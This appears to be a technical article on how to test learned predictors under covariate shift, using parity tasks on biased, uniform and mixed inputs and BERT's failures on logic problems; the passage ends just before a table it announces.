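# Testing learned predictors on mixtures of training and uniform inputs

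## Rules, input distributions and the parity problem

In supervised learning, a computer program fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the things in them. Developers usually test the model by holding back some of the examples, running the finished model on them and counting its mistakes. The held-back examples come from the same source as the training data, so a low count is good evidence that the model works on inputs from that source, but much weaker evidence that it works on other inputs. The model may match the correct rule on nearly every input the source tends to produce but differ from it on most others. One way to find out whether it does is to change the source deliberately, in training as well as in testing.

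### Predictors, rules and error rates

A predictor is the fixed function from inputs to labels that a model computes after training. The true rule is the function that labels every input correctly, in both training and testing. An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. A predictor's error rate on a distribution is the probability that the predictor and the true rule give different labels to an input drawn at random from that distribution. The same predictor can therefore have very different error rates on different distributions.

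Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and testing while the rule behind the labels stays the same. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that has to work in New York but was trained only on images from California. What counts as a pedestrian is the same in both places, even though the streets differ. Because the rule is fixed, a rise in the error rate during testing has to come from the predictor rather than from a change in the correct answers.

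Most of the predictors discussed here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to set them. Training starts from random weights. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of labelled examples, measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels (the loss), and computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves a little way in the opposite direction:

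θ ← θ − γ · g

θ stands for all the weights, g for the gradient averaged over the batch, and γ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Some experiments use fresh examples at every step, and others pass through a fixed training set many times. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different predictors.

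### Parity

Each bit is either +1 or −1. The parity of a set of bits is their product, which is +1 if the set holds an even number of −1s and −1 if it holds an odd number. For example, if inputs have four bits and the label is the parity of the first, second and fourth, the input (+1, −1, −1, +1) has the label (+1)(−1)(+1) = −1. The third bit doesn't affect the label because it is outside the set.

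| Input | −1s among bits 1, 2 and 4 | True label | Product of bits 1 and 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 2 | +1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1, +1, −1) | 3 | −1 | +1 |

The last column shows a wrong guess at the rule that leaves out the fourth bit. It matches the true label exactly when the fourth bit is +1, so it is right on eight of the sixteen possible inputs. This is no better than tossing a coin, even though the guess uses two of the three relevant bits and no irrelevant ones.

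In the general parity problem, an input has d bits, and the label is the product of the k bits in some set S. The learner sees inputs and labels and has to work out S, or at least compute the same function. The parity is called sparse when k is small and stays fixed as d grows, and full when k equals d.

### Uniform, biased and mixed inputs

Under the uniform distribution, U, all 2ᵈ inputs are equally likely, as if each bit were set by tossing a fair coin. Under the biased distribution, B, the bits are also independent, but each is +1 with probability p above one half. The distribution of one such bit is usually written Rad(p), short for Rademacher. Its mean is μ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a fair coin has μ = 0 and a bit that is always +1 has μ = 1.

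The running example comes from an experiment by Medvedev and colleagues with d = 50, k = 25 and μ = 0.96, so p = 0.98. An input from B contains one −1 on average, and about 36% of inputs from B contain none. An input from U contains about 25, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

A mixture with weight λ on U draws each whole input from U with probability λ and from B otherwise. This is different from choosing a milder bias. In the running example, a half-and-half mixture produces inputs with about one −1 or about twenty-five, and almost never thirteen, whereas independent bits with the same average (p = 0.74) would usually produce about thirteen.

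Training and testing can use different mixtures, so two weights are needed. The training weight α is the share of training inputs that come from U, and the test weight λ is the share of test inputs that do. In-distribution error is the error rate on fresh inputs where λ equals α. Uniform error is the error rate at λ = 1, and since U counts every input equally, it is also the fraction of all possible inputs that the predictor gets wrong. A train–test grid sets out the error rates with a row for each α and a column for each λ. For any one predictor, the error on a mixture is just a weighted average:

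error at λ = λ · (error on U) + (1 − λ) · (error on B)

The error rate of a constant guess also depends on λ. On U the labels split evenly, so a predictor that always answers +1 is wrong half the time. On B the average label is μᵏ, because the bits are independent. This is about 0.36 in the running example, so 68% of the labels are +1 and the same predictor is wrong only 32% of the time. A predictor can therefore reach 32% error on B without learning anything.

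### Why parity makes a good test

The correct label for any input, including inputs that never appear in training, is the product of k numbers, so an experimenter can estimate the uniform error as precisely as time allows. Few practical tasks have this advantage. For example, a person has to label an unusual photograph, and some have no clearly correct label.

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, define the influence of a bit as the probability, over uniform inputs, that flipping it changes the label. For parity, each relevant bit has influence 1, the maximum, and every other bit has influence 0. A predictor that ignores a relevant bit mislabels exactly half of all inputs, because it gives the same answer for two inputs that differ only in that bit, and their labels are opposite.

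The four-bit table is one example of the general fact that two different parities are uncorrelated under U. Multiplying the parity of S by the parity of another set cancels every bit the two sets share, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. The product is therefore the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the sets, and under U it averages zero unless the sets are identical. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that all wrong guesses therefore look alike to any method that improves its guess gradually. In the running example, a guess with 24 of the 25 relevant bits scores 50%, the same as a guess with none of them.

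### Enough data, too little signal

The data still contain enough information to identify the rule. Suppose a learner knows that 25 of 50 bits matter but not which. There are about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ candidate sets. A wrong set gives the right label on a uniform input half the time, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is below one in 9,000. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that about k log d examples are enough to identify a rule that depends on k of d bits. That figure assumes unlimited computing time, and checking 10¹⁴ sets one by one would take a lot of computation.

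A much faster method works when the labels contain no errors. Recode +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, and let s₁ to s₄ be unknowns equal to 1 for relevant bits and 0 for the rest. The input (+1, −1, −1, +1) with label −1 then becomes the equation s₂ + s₃ = 1, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Each example gives one such equation in d unknowns, and the system can be solved by Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for linear equations. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) state in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that this takes on the order of d uniform examples. The method fails when the labels are noisy. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that even at a very low noise rate, finding a sparse parity takes a number of computational steps that grows like d to a power proportional to k.

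Gradient training is in a weaker position, because it works with averages over examples and never solves the equations jointly. The simplest thing such an average could pick up is a tendency of the label to go along with one particular bit. Under U there is none: once k is at least 2, the label multiplied by any single bit averages zero, for relevant and irrelevant bits alike. In a batch of 64 examples that average typically strays from zero by about 0.125 through chance alone. Whatever signal exists lies in correlations with larger groups of bits, and it shrinks quickly as k grows. (Biased inputs do tie single relevant bits to the label, which is why they can help in training.)

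The formal version of this argument uses statistical queries, in which the learner can ask for the average of any quantity over the distribution but receives the answer with a small error. Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm of this kind learns the class of all parities. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that neural networks can represent every parity with a modest number of units but cannot learn the class in polynomially many steps by gradient descent, modelled as statistical queries. For a parity of k bits, Cornacchia and colleagues give the computation required as d raised to a power proportional to k.

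The bound assumes gradients of limited precision, and small-batch SGD can get around it on a network built to emulate another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, though nobody trains such networks in practice. The bound also concerns the worst parity in a large class, so it leaves open whether one particular parity is hard. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for any fixed parity of sufficient size, gradient descent with added random noise makes no meaningful progress on a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights, unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of relevant bits. A network with k + 1 hidden units could represent the rule exactly, so the failure lies in the training. But because of the constants in the proof, the guarantee for 50 relevant bits lapses within fifteen steps, so experiments are needed to find out what happens at sizes like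 that of the running example.

### What gradient training can learn from uniform inputs

Networks can learn parities when k, the number of relevant bits, is small. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant bits. With the best of four learning rates, every configuration found the rule within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. They attribute this to a slight difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits, which builds up in the weights well before it affects the error. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that a run has failed, at least for sparse parities.

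*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) covers the rest of the range. When k is fixed, ordinary two-layer networks can learn from about dᵏ⁻¹ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. When k and d − k both grow with d, SGD with large batches and limited gradient precision fails on fully connected networks if the random starting weights do not favour some input positions over others. The running example falls in this second case because half its bits are relevant.

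Whether a network can learn a parity of nearly all the input bits depends on its starting weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns such parities perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. With Gaussian weights, it does no better than guessing. For the full parity, this is because the weighted sum reaching a hidden unit with ±1 weights reveals how many input bits differ from that unit's weights, and whether that number is even or odd determines the label up to a fixed sign. With Gaussian weights, the sum no longer gives an exact count. The success with ±1 weights is fragile. In their experiments on the full parity of 50 bits, accuracy dropped as they added noise to these weights, and weights chosen at random from −2, −1, 1 and 2 did not work either. Common practice is closer to the Gaussian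 case, so the ±1 result is best read as an exception.

The number of input bits matters as well as the share that are relevant. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used uniform inputs with about half the bits relevant and trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes. A plain feed-forward network reliably learned the rule for 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and for 22 bits from ten times as many. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, so the network learned the whole function from roughly an eighth of them. A small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) also learned the rule for 16 bits from the same fixed set of 8,000 examples, but with fresh examples at every step it did not learn the rule for more than 10 bits within its 10,000 steps. Paren attributes this to slower optimisation on more varied data, and the training results support that explanation.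 At 18 bits with 80,000 examples, the transformer labelled only 50.6% of its training set correctly, but it reached 100% on both training and test data when the number of steps grew with the data.

Experiments on a dozen or so bits can thus miss the difficulty, but it is plain at 50 bits with 25 relevant. Medvedev and colleagues trained a two-layer network for a million SGD steps on fresh uniform inputs, in batches of 64. The network still had not learned the rule after these 64 million examples, although 60 examples would have been enough to identify it.

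## What a test on the training distribution leaves undecided

A developer who cannot get a network to learn from uniform inputs might train it on biased ones instead and find that it labels nearly all held-out biased inputs correctly. The developer still would not know which function the network computes, because many functions agree on the inputs that the biased distribution usually produces.

### The five-minus example

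Suppose, in the running example with 50 bits, 25 of them relevant, a predictor gives the right label whenever an input contains at most five −1s and answers +1 to everything else. Only about 0.048% of inputs from B contain more than five −1s. About half of those have the label +1 anyway, so the predictor's error on B is about 0.024%. In a test on 8,192 fresh inputs from B, it makes about two mistakes on average, and in about one such test in seven it makes none.

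The same predictor is useless on U, where its error is almost exactly 50%. Only 2,369,936 of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about two in a billion, contain five or fewer −1s. On the rest, the predictor always answers +1 and is wrong half the time.

A much larger test on B would reveal the problem. A million inputs would produce about 240 mistakes, all on inputs with six or more −1s, and a careful tester would notice the pattern. But the same construction works with a threshold of ten, and no test of practical size on B would catch that predictor. A sample of 64 million inputs from B usually contains none with more than ten −1s, while only about one uniform input in 84,000 has ten or fewer.

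Gradient training can give a similar result. Cornacchia and Mossel trained a two-layer network on the parity of 20 bits out of 100, using biased inputs with p = 0.975. They trained it until it converged on the biased inputs, and its error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout. That error alone doesn't show where the network's answers start to go wrong, so the network may not have a sharp threshold like the predictor above.

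### Hamming mixtures

Cornacchia and Mossel also define a family of functions that makes the ambiguity precise. They write H(x) for the number of +1s in an input, its Hamming weight. A Hamming mixture uses two sets of bits, S and T, and a threshold ε between 0 and 1:

G(x) = parity of S, if H(x) ≤ εd
G(x) = parity of T, if H(x) > εd

Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 1/4 and the threshold is at three eighths of the bits. A typical input then has d/4 +1s and falls on the S side. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such counts stray from their average, puts the chance of landing on the T side below e^(−d/32). For 1,000 bits that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A learner with any realistic number of samples therefore receives only labels that come from the parity of S. It would receive the same data if the true rule were the parity of S everywhere, so any learning procedure produces the same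 predictor in both cases, and that predictor must be wrong in at least one of them. Uniform inputs have about d/2 +1s, so nearly all of them lie on the T side, where the two candidate rules disagree half the time.

The biased inputs of the running example are at the other end, with about 49 +1s each, so the parity of T is the one the learner encounters. With a threshold of 44 +1s, the mixture is the same as the five-minus predictor, except that it uses a second parity where that predictor gives a constant answer.

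What the training data leave undecided depends on what the learner assumes, and an ordinary network assumes very little. A learner that assumes the rule is a parity can identify it from biased inputs. About 37% of inputs from B contain exactly one −1, and the label of such an input is −1 if that bit is relevant and +1 if it isn't. On average, about 600 inputs are enough to settle all 50 bits this way. Cornacchia and Mossel accept that biased samples identify the relevant bits. But they argue that gradient descent on a fully connected network does not build in the assumption that the rule is a parity, so the network need not treat inputs with 25 −1s consistently with inputs that have one.

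They also prove a negative result for training in stages, where each stage has its own bias and the last is uniform. For any fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent fails to learn, leaving the finished network almost uncorrelated with it on U. The proof requires that S and T share no bits, that both sets grow more slowly than the square root of d while T keeps growing, and that the network size, the number of steps and the gradient precision grow only polynomially. Roughly, all the biased stages can fall on the S side of the threshold, and learning S does not help with T. They conjecture that shifting the bias continuously would work, because the network would then be trained on inputs of every Hamming weight.

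### How far the error can rise

A general bound does connect the error rates on two distributions. Write P(x) for the probability of an input under the old distribution, Q(x) for its probability under the new one, and w for the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all inputs. The error on Q is the total probability, under Q, of the inputs that the predictor gets wrong. For each of those inputs Q(x) is at most w · P(x), so

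error on Q ≤ w · (error on P)

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) give a short proof of this kind in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) credits Cortes and colleagues (2010) with the idea of limiting this ratio.

For a move from B to U in the running example, the ratio is largest for the input of all −1s. Its probability is 0.5⁵⁰ under U and 0.02⁵⁰ under B, so w is 25⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The bound is informative only if the error on B is below about 10⁻⁷⁰. Typical uniform inputs also have very large ratios; one with twenty-five −1s has a ratio of about 4 × 10²⁷.

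The largest ratio of an input's probability under B to its probability under U is 1.96⁵⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁴, which is just as useless in practice. A predictor that is wrong on exactly the inputs with five or fewer −1s has a uniform error of two in a billion and an error of 99.95% on B. A predictor with low uniform error is right on almost all possible inputs, but those may not be the inputs it is given.

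The bound becomes useful once the training distribution includes some uniform inputs. If a share α of training inputs comes from U, every input is at least α times as likely in training as it is under U, so w is at most 1/α. With α = 0.01, an in-distribution error of 0.024% guarantees a uniform error of at most 2.4%. The five-minus predictor could not reach an in-distribution error that low on this mixture, because the uniform inputs alone would add half a percentage point to its error.

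This guarantee applies to a finished predictor and leaves open whether training can find one with low error. Ben-David and colleagues proved that even when no event is more than twice as likely in testing as in training, the number of samples some problems need grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Pagnoni and colleagues reply that the problem used in that proof is hard even without a shift. They argue that if a class of rules is efficiently learnable without a shift, it stays learnable with one, though the resources needed grow polynomially with w. This result is useful when w is 100 but not when it is 25⁵⁰.

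### Logic problems that BERT seemed to have mastered

The five-minus predictor is artificial, but a similar gap appeared in a study of a trained language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, on small logic problems. Each problem states some facts and rules about a person called Alice and asks whether a further statement follows. A simple one might read:

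- Facts: Alice is kind.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If kind and calm, then brave. If proud, then rude.
- Query: Is Alice brave?

The answer is yes, after two steps. Forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts from the facts, adds the conclusion of each rule whose conditions it has established, and repeats until nothing new appears. The number of steps needed is the depth of the problem.

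Each problem used 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. Depths ranged from 0 to 6. The adjectives carried no meaning and the wording followed a template, so solving the problems required no knowledge of the world.

Uniform sampling would have left smaller problems almost untested, because more than 99.99% of the problems drawn would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two other methods. In Rule-Priority (RP), a program draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, picks a query and works out the answer by forward chaining. In Label-Priority (LP), the program first chooses which statements will be true, then draws facts and rules consistent with them. Both methods can produce every problem in the space, and a given problem has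 the same correct answer under both, so switching from RP to LP is a pure covariate shift.

For each method, they generated 80,000 problems at each depth, 560,000 in all, and held some back for testing. They also trained a model on both sets combined and tested it on LP*, a version of LP that tends to allow more alternative proofs of the same statement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth. "RP → LP" means the model was trained on RP and tested on LP.

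| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

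The model trained on LP answered 99.9% of two-step LP problems correctly but only 53.0% of two-step RP problems, barely better than chance. Training on both kinds removed the gap, and a developer with only those two test sets would have found nothing wrong. But the small change that produced LP* lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55.2%.

### Why BERT missed a rule it could represent

A lack of capacity cannot explain these failures. Zhang and colleagues prove that a BERT model with n layers can solve every problem of up to n − 2 steps, and they set the weights of the standard twelve-layer version by hand so that it answered all problems of depth 10 or less correctly. In their construction, the bottom layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one step of forward chaining. Every adjective has its own signature vector. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information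 between positions in the text, matches each condition of a rule to conclusions with the same signature and copies their truth value. A condition that has been established arrives as a number between 0.8 and 1, and one that hasn't as a number between 0 and 0.2. Rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true. For a rule whose conditions have the values a, b and c, the layer then computes

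10 · [ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)]

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Three established conditions add up to at least 2.4, which gives an output of 1. If one is missing the sum is at most 2.2, and the output is 0.

Training did not produce these weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT relied on statistical features, which are simple properties of a problem that correlate with the answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a problem with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the RP set, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules had that answer, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. The answer is also more likely to be "true" when a problem has more facts, and less likely when its rules are longer on average, because a rule with many conditions is harder to trigger. The strength of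 these correlations differs between RP and LP, so a predictor that uses them loses accuracy when the sampling changes.

To test this explanation, they built a balanced version of RP in which "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary RP fell from 95.5% on RP to 88.3% on the balanced set. The model trained on balanced data also scored lower on the balanced set (94.4%) than on RP (97.0%), so the balanced problems were probably somewhat harder in themselves. Reliance on the number of rules more plausibly accounts for the difference between the two drops, about five percentage points, than for the whole of the first, so their claim that nothing else can explain the first drop is too strong. Training on balanced data gave better evidence that the feature harmed generalisation, because it raised accuracy on LP from 57.3% to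 68.1% at depth 6, although most of the failure remained.

Nor can a developer simply remove every such feature. If a share q of the problems with some property have the answer "true", keeping equal numbers of both answers means generating about 1/(2(1 − q)) times as many problems as one ends up with. The cost climbs quickly as properties combine:

| Known property of an RP problem | Answer is "true" | Oversampling needed |
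|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

A model can rely on such features even when the problem itself always determines the answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) had already found this in much simpler settings in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where one feature fully determines the label, as an animal's shape might, and another only correlates with it, as the background might. Gradient-trained classifiers still used the second feature, even though they could have reached perfect accuracy without it. They trace this to geometric and statistical skews that the correlation creates in the training data.

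### Later models on the same and similar problems

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a newer kind of transformer on RP problems alone. One version had to answer at once, while the other learned to write out each step of forward chaining first, listing the known facts, the rule it was applying and the new fact that followed. The version that wrote out its steps had an accuracy of 1.0 on RP and 0.999 on LP, well above the other version on both. A model that writes out its steps has to learn only how to apply one rule at a time, whereas a model that answers at once has to fit up to six steps into its layers.

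So a model trained on one sampling method can do very well on another. The comparison with BERT is loose, however, because the new problems had at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules, and in the original RP data the rule count clearly favoured "true" only above 40 rules. György and colleagues also point out that an accuracy of 0.999 is still not exact. It amounts to about two wrong answers on their 2,048 test problems.

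A model's written reasoning steps can also follow the training distribution too closely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model trained to apply a letter substitution twice in a row. When asked to apply it only once to AABD, the model wrote out a longer chain that included the correct answer, NNOQ, but gave AABD as its final answer. Applying the substitution twice to AABD gives AABD again, so the model had used the same number of steps as in training.

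The results of small-scale experiments vary with the task and the training data. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models gave valid answers to 99.8% of problems like those in training. That fell to between 4% and 35% when the length of the problems changed, and to zero when their structure changed. Written steps almost always helped. By contrast, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that trained only on problems needing at most four steps along a chain, then solved every test problem, including ones needing up to eleven. It had learned to follow the chain link by link, so a model trained on a narrow distribution can still learn a rule that works outside it.

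The training data for large commercial models are not public, so nobody outside the developer can say exactly which test problems are in-distribution. Researchers can still test a model by asking the same question in two equivalent ways. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with long chains of statements about who stands in front of or behind whom. On chains of up to 128 steps, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were right at least 94.0% of the time. At 1,024 steps they scored 77.5% and 76.0%, and gave the same answer to both wordings in only about 67% of cases. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on one wording and 72.0% on the other, but got exactly one of the two right in 32.9% of pairs. Two error rates can therefore be nearly equal even when many of the mistakes are on different problems.

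The length of a deduction may not be the main difficulty for every model. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested small open-weight models, separately varying the deduction's length, the number of irrelevant rules and the presence of a contradiction. Contradictions caused the most trouble. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to work through the deduction and ignore the contradiction, while models tuned for reasoning noticed it more often but not reliably.

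### What learning theory promised

A learning theorist could object that none of these models failed at the task it was given. The standard definition of successful learning, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's error on the distribution that supplied the training examples is at most some small ε. Measuring error only on that distribution makes the theory very general. For linear rules, as György and colleagues note, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, whatever the distribution, and the learner never has to see most of the possible inputs. By this standard, the five-minus predictor succeeded, and so did BERT on each of its own test sets.

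The objection is valid but limited. Low error on typical inputs is enough for many products, but people often claim more. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies had taken near-perfect scores on such problems as evidence that models could reliably emulate the correct reasoning. The claim that a model has learned the rule covers inputs that rarely or never occur in training, and PAC learning does not support the claim for those inputs.

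György and colleagues argue that models that reason should meet the stricter standard of exact learning, which Angluin introduced in 1988 and which requires the right answer on every input. This is the same as requiring zero error on every distribution, since a distribution can put all its weight on a single mislabelled input. They argue that this standard is reasonable for logic and arithmetic, where every well-formed question has a clear correct answer, but would make no sense for recognising photographs. A much weaker standard can still rule out a predictor that is wrong on half of all inputs.

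They also prove that if two candidate rules disagree on a share q of the training distribution, then with fewer than 1/(2q) examples every learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of the two. For the true parity and the five-minus predictor on B, the bound is about 2,100 examples. With a threshold of ten instead of five, the bound is about 270 million.

The same theorem limits what a test on uniform inputs can establish. György and colleagues split an input of d bits into two binary numbers and compare the rules "the left number is greater than the right" and "the left number is greater than or equal to the right". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal. With 50 bits, that happens in one uniform input out of about 33.5 million, so a predictor could follow the wrong rule and pass almost any uniform test. Parity is much easier to test, since a predictor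 that computes the wrong parity fails on about half of all uniform inputs.

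## Choosing the test distributions

A test on B can miss a wrong rule that a test on U would expose, and a test on U can miss other errors. To see how a predictor's error changes between B and U, a tester can start from B and either replace a growing share of the biased inputs with uniform ones, or keep the bits independent and gradually lower each bit's probability of being +1 from 0.98 to 0.5. Both methods end at U, but the inputs they use along the way are very different. Only the test inputs change, since the predictor is fixed once training has finished.

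### Mixing biased and uniform inputs

A mixture gives each input a weighted average of its probabilities under B and U, and the inputs that the predictor gets wrong are the same under every test distribution. The predictor's error rate is therefore a weighted average too:

error(λ) = (1 − λ) · error(B) + λ · error(U)

The error on a mixture changes linearly with λ, so the errors on B and U determine the error on every mixture. The five-minus predictor has an error of 0.024% on B and 50% on U, so its error must be about 12.5% at λ = 0.25 and 25% at λ = 0.5. Because a straight line is highest at one of its ends, no mixture can produce a higher error than the worse of B and U.

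The line applies to a single predictor, so in a train–test grid it holds along each row, where the training weight is fixed, but not down a column, where each entry comes from a different training run. A row averaged over several seeds is still straight, because an average of straight lines is a straight line. The identity also holds for any other average over inputs, such as the mean loss. It fails for ratios such as the share of a predictor's +1 answers that are correct, because the number of +1 answers also changes with λ.

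Tests at intermediate weights therefore add no information about the predictor, but they can check the sampling. Suppose a tester runs the five-minus predictor on 8,192 fresh inputs at each of λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. By chance alone, the result at λ = 0.5 would typically differ from the average of the other two by about 0.55 percentage points, so a gap of two points suggests a fault in the test.

An easy mistake is to mix individual bits instead of whole inputs. At λ = 0.5 this produces independent bits with p = 0.74, so almost every input has more than five −1s, and the measured error is close to 50% instead of 25%. The measured errors can also deviate from the line if the network's output for one input depends on the other inputs in its batch. This happens when a developer leaves batch normalisation in training mode, where it rescales the network's internal values using batch averages.

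We can check the identity by hand on a small parity task from *The Geometry of Logic* (2026). Each input has ten bits. Five of them determine the label, and the other five share one value that has no effect on it, so there are 64 distinct inputs. In one test set, the 32 inputs whose shared value agrees with the label appear four times each, and the other 32 appear once each. A second test set reverses these frequencies. A predictor that copies the shared value is wrong on 20% of the first set and 80% of the second. The two sets together contain every input exactly five times, so the pooled set is uniform. The predictor's error on it is 50%, halfway between the other two.

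### From in-distribution error to uniform error

At λ = α the line gives the in-distribution error. Since the error on B cannot be negative, this is at least α · error(U), which leads back to the earlier limit on uniform error for any α above zero:

error(U) ≤ in-distribution error / α

With α = 0.05, a predictor with an in-distribution error of 1% can have a uniform error as high as 20%. This happens when it makes no mistakes on B, because all its mistakes are then on the uniform inputs, which make up a twentieth of the total. For the same in-distribution error, its uniform error is 10.5% if its error on B is 0.5%, and 1% if its error on B is 1%.

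A predictor that does no better than guessing on U has an in-distribution error of at least α/2, or 2.5% when α is 0.05, so an error of 1% rules out guessing. When α is 0.01, the same 1% error rules out nothing, because the error on U could be as high as the in-distribution error divided by α, which is 100%. The error on B is at most the in-distribution error divided by 1 − α, which is only 1.05% when α is 0.05. If a model is trained mostly on biased inputs, we can therefore learn a lot about its error on B from its test score but almost nothing about its error on U.

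Ratios of probabilities also bound quantities other than error. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses them to bound the influence of a bit under any distribution in terms of its influence under U. The smallest ratio gives the lower bound and the largest gives the upper bound.

A predictor that ignores its input can reach the limit on uniform error exactly. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, study parity on inputs that are fully uniform with probability ρ. Otherwise, only the irrelevant bits are uniform, and the relevant ones are all +1 or all −1 with equal probability. For models that write out intermediate steps, they assume that the number of relevant bits is a power of two, and therefore even, so the label is +1 whenever the relevant bits are all equal.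 A predictor that always answers +1 makes no mistakes on those inputs and is wrong on half of the uniform ones. Its error on the mixture is ρ/2, and dividing by ρ gives a limit of 50%, which is its true uniform error. With ρ = 0.1, it would be right on 95% of inputs from the mixture.

A better learning method does not remove the problem by itself. A lemma in *Statistical optimality conditions for compressive ensembles* (2021) applies to any learning method and any base distribution, mixed with a share ζ of inputs that the base distribution never produces. If the pool of new inputs is at least twice as large as the expected number of training examples drawn from it, the learner's excess error on some mixture of this kind is at least a constant times ζ. Many of the new inputs never appear in training, and without an assumption about the labeling rule, the examples that do appear don't determine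 the labels of the rest.

Dividing by α also magnifies any inaccuracy in the measurement. Suppose the in-distribution error is 1%, all of it from uniform inputs, and the tester knows that the error on B is zero. An estimate from 8,192 mixed inputs has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, which becomes 2.2 points after division by 0.05. Only about 410 of those inputs come from U. Drawing all 8,192 from U would estimate the 20% uniform error with a standard error of about 0.44 points, so testing on U directly is much better whenever possible.

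Wrong labels in the test set cause a larger problem. Medvedev and colleagues also ran their parity experiment with label noise of 2% and 5%, meaning that this share of labels had the wrong sign. On test labels with 2% noise, a perfect predictor has a measured error of 2%, and dividing by 0.05 gives a bound of 40%. If a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the tester should first correct for it:

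true error = (measured error − η) / (1 − 2η)

With parity, the tester can compute clean labels. For tasks where even the best available rule makes mistakes, *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) splits the upper bound on test error into two parts, the predictor's disagreement with that rule and the rule's own error. Only the disagreement then has to be related to the training distribution.

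### Changing the bias of every bit

Cornacchia and Mossel train networks on inputs whose bias moves towards one half, either in steps or gradually. A tester can use the same path on a finished predictor. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that a bit is −1. All inputs with the same number of −1s then have the same probability, so what matters is eₘ, the share of inputs with exactly m −1s that the predictor gets wrong. Writing C(d, m) for the number of such inputs,

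error(q) = Σ C(d, m) · qᵐ · (1 − q)ᵈ⁻ᵐ · eₘ, summed over m from 0 to d

This is a polynomial in q, and therefore in p, of degree at most d. Unlike the error on a mixture, it can be nonlinear. For the five-minus predictor, eₘ is zero up to m = 5 and almost exactly one half for nearly every larger m. The table compares this predictor with one that has a threshold of ten instead of five. The last column gives the five-minus predictor's error on a mixture of B and U with the same average number of −1s.

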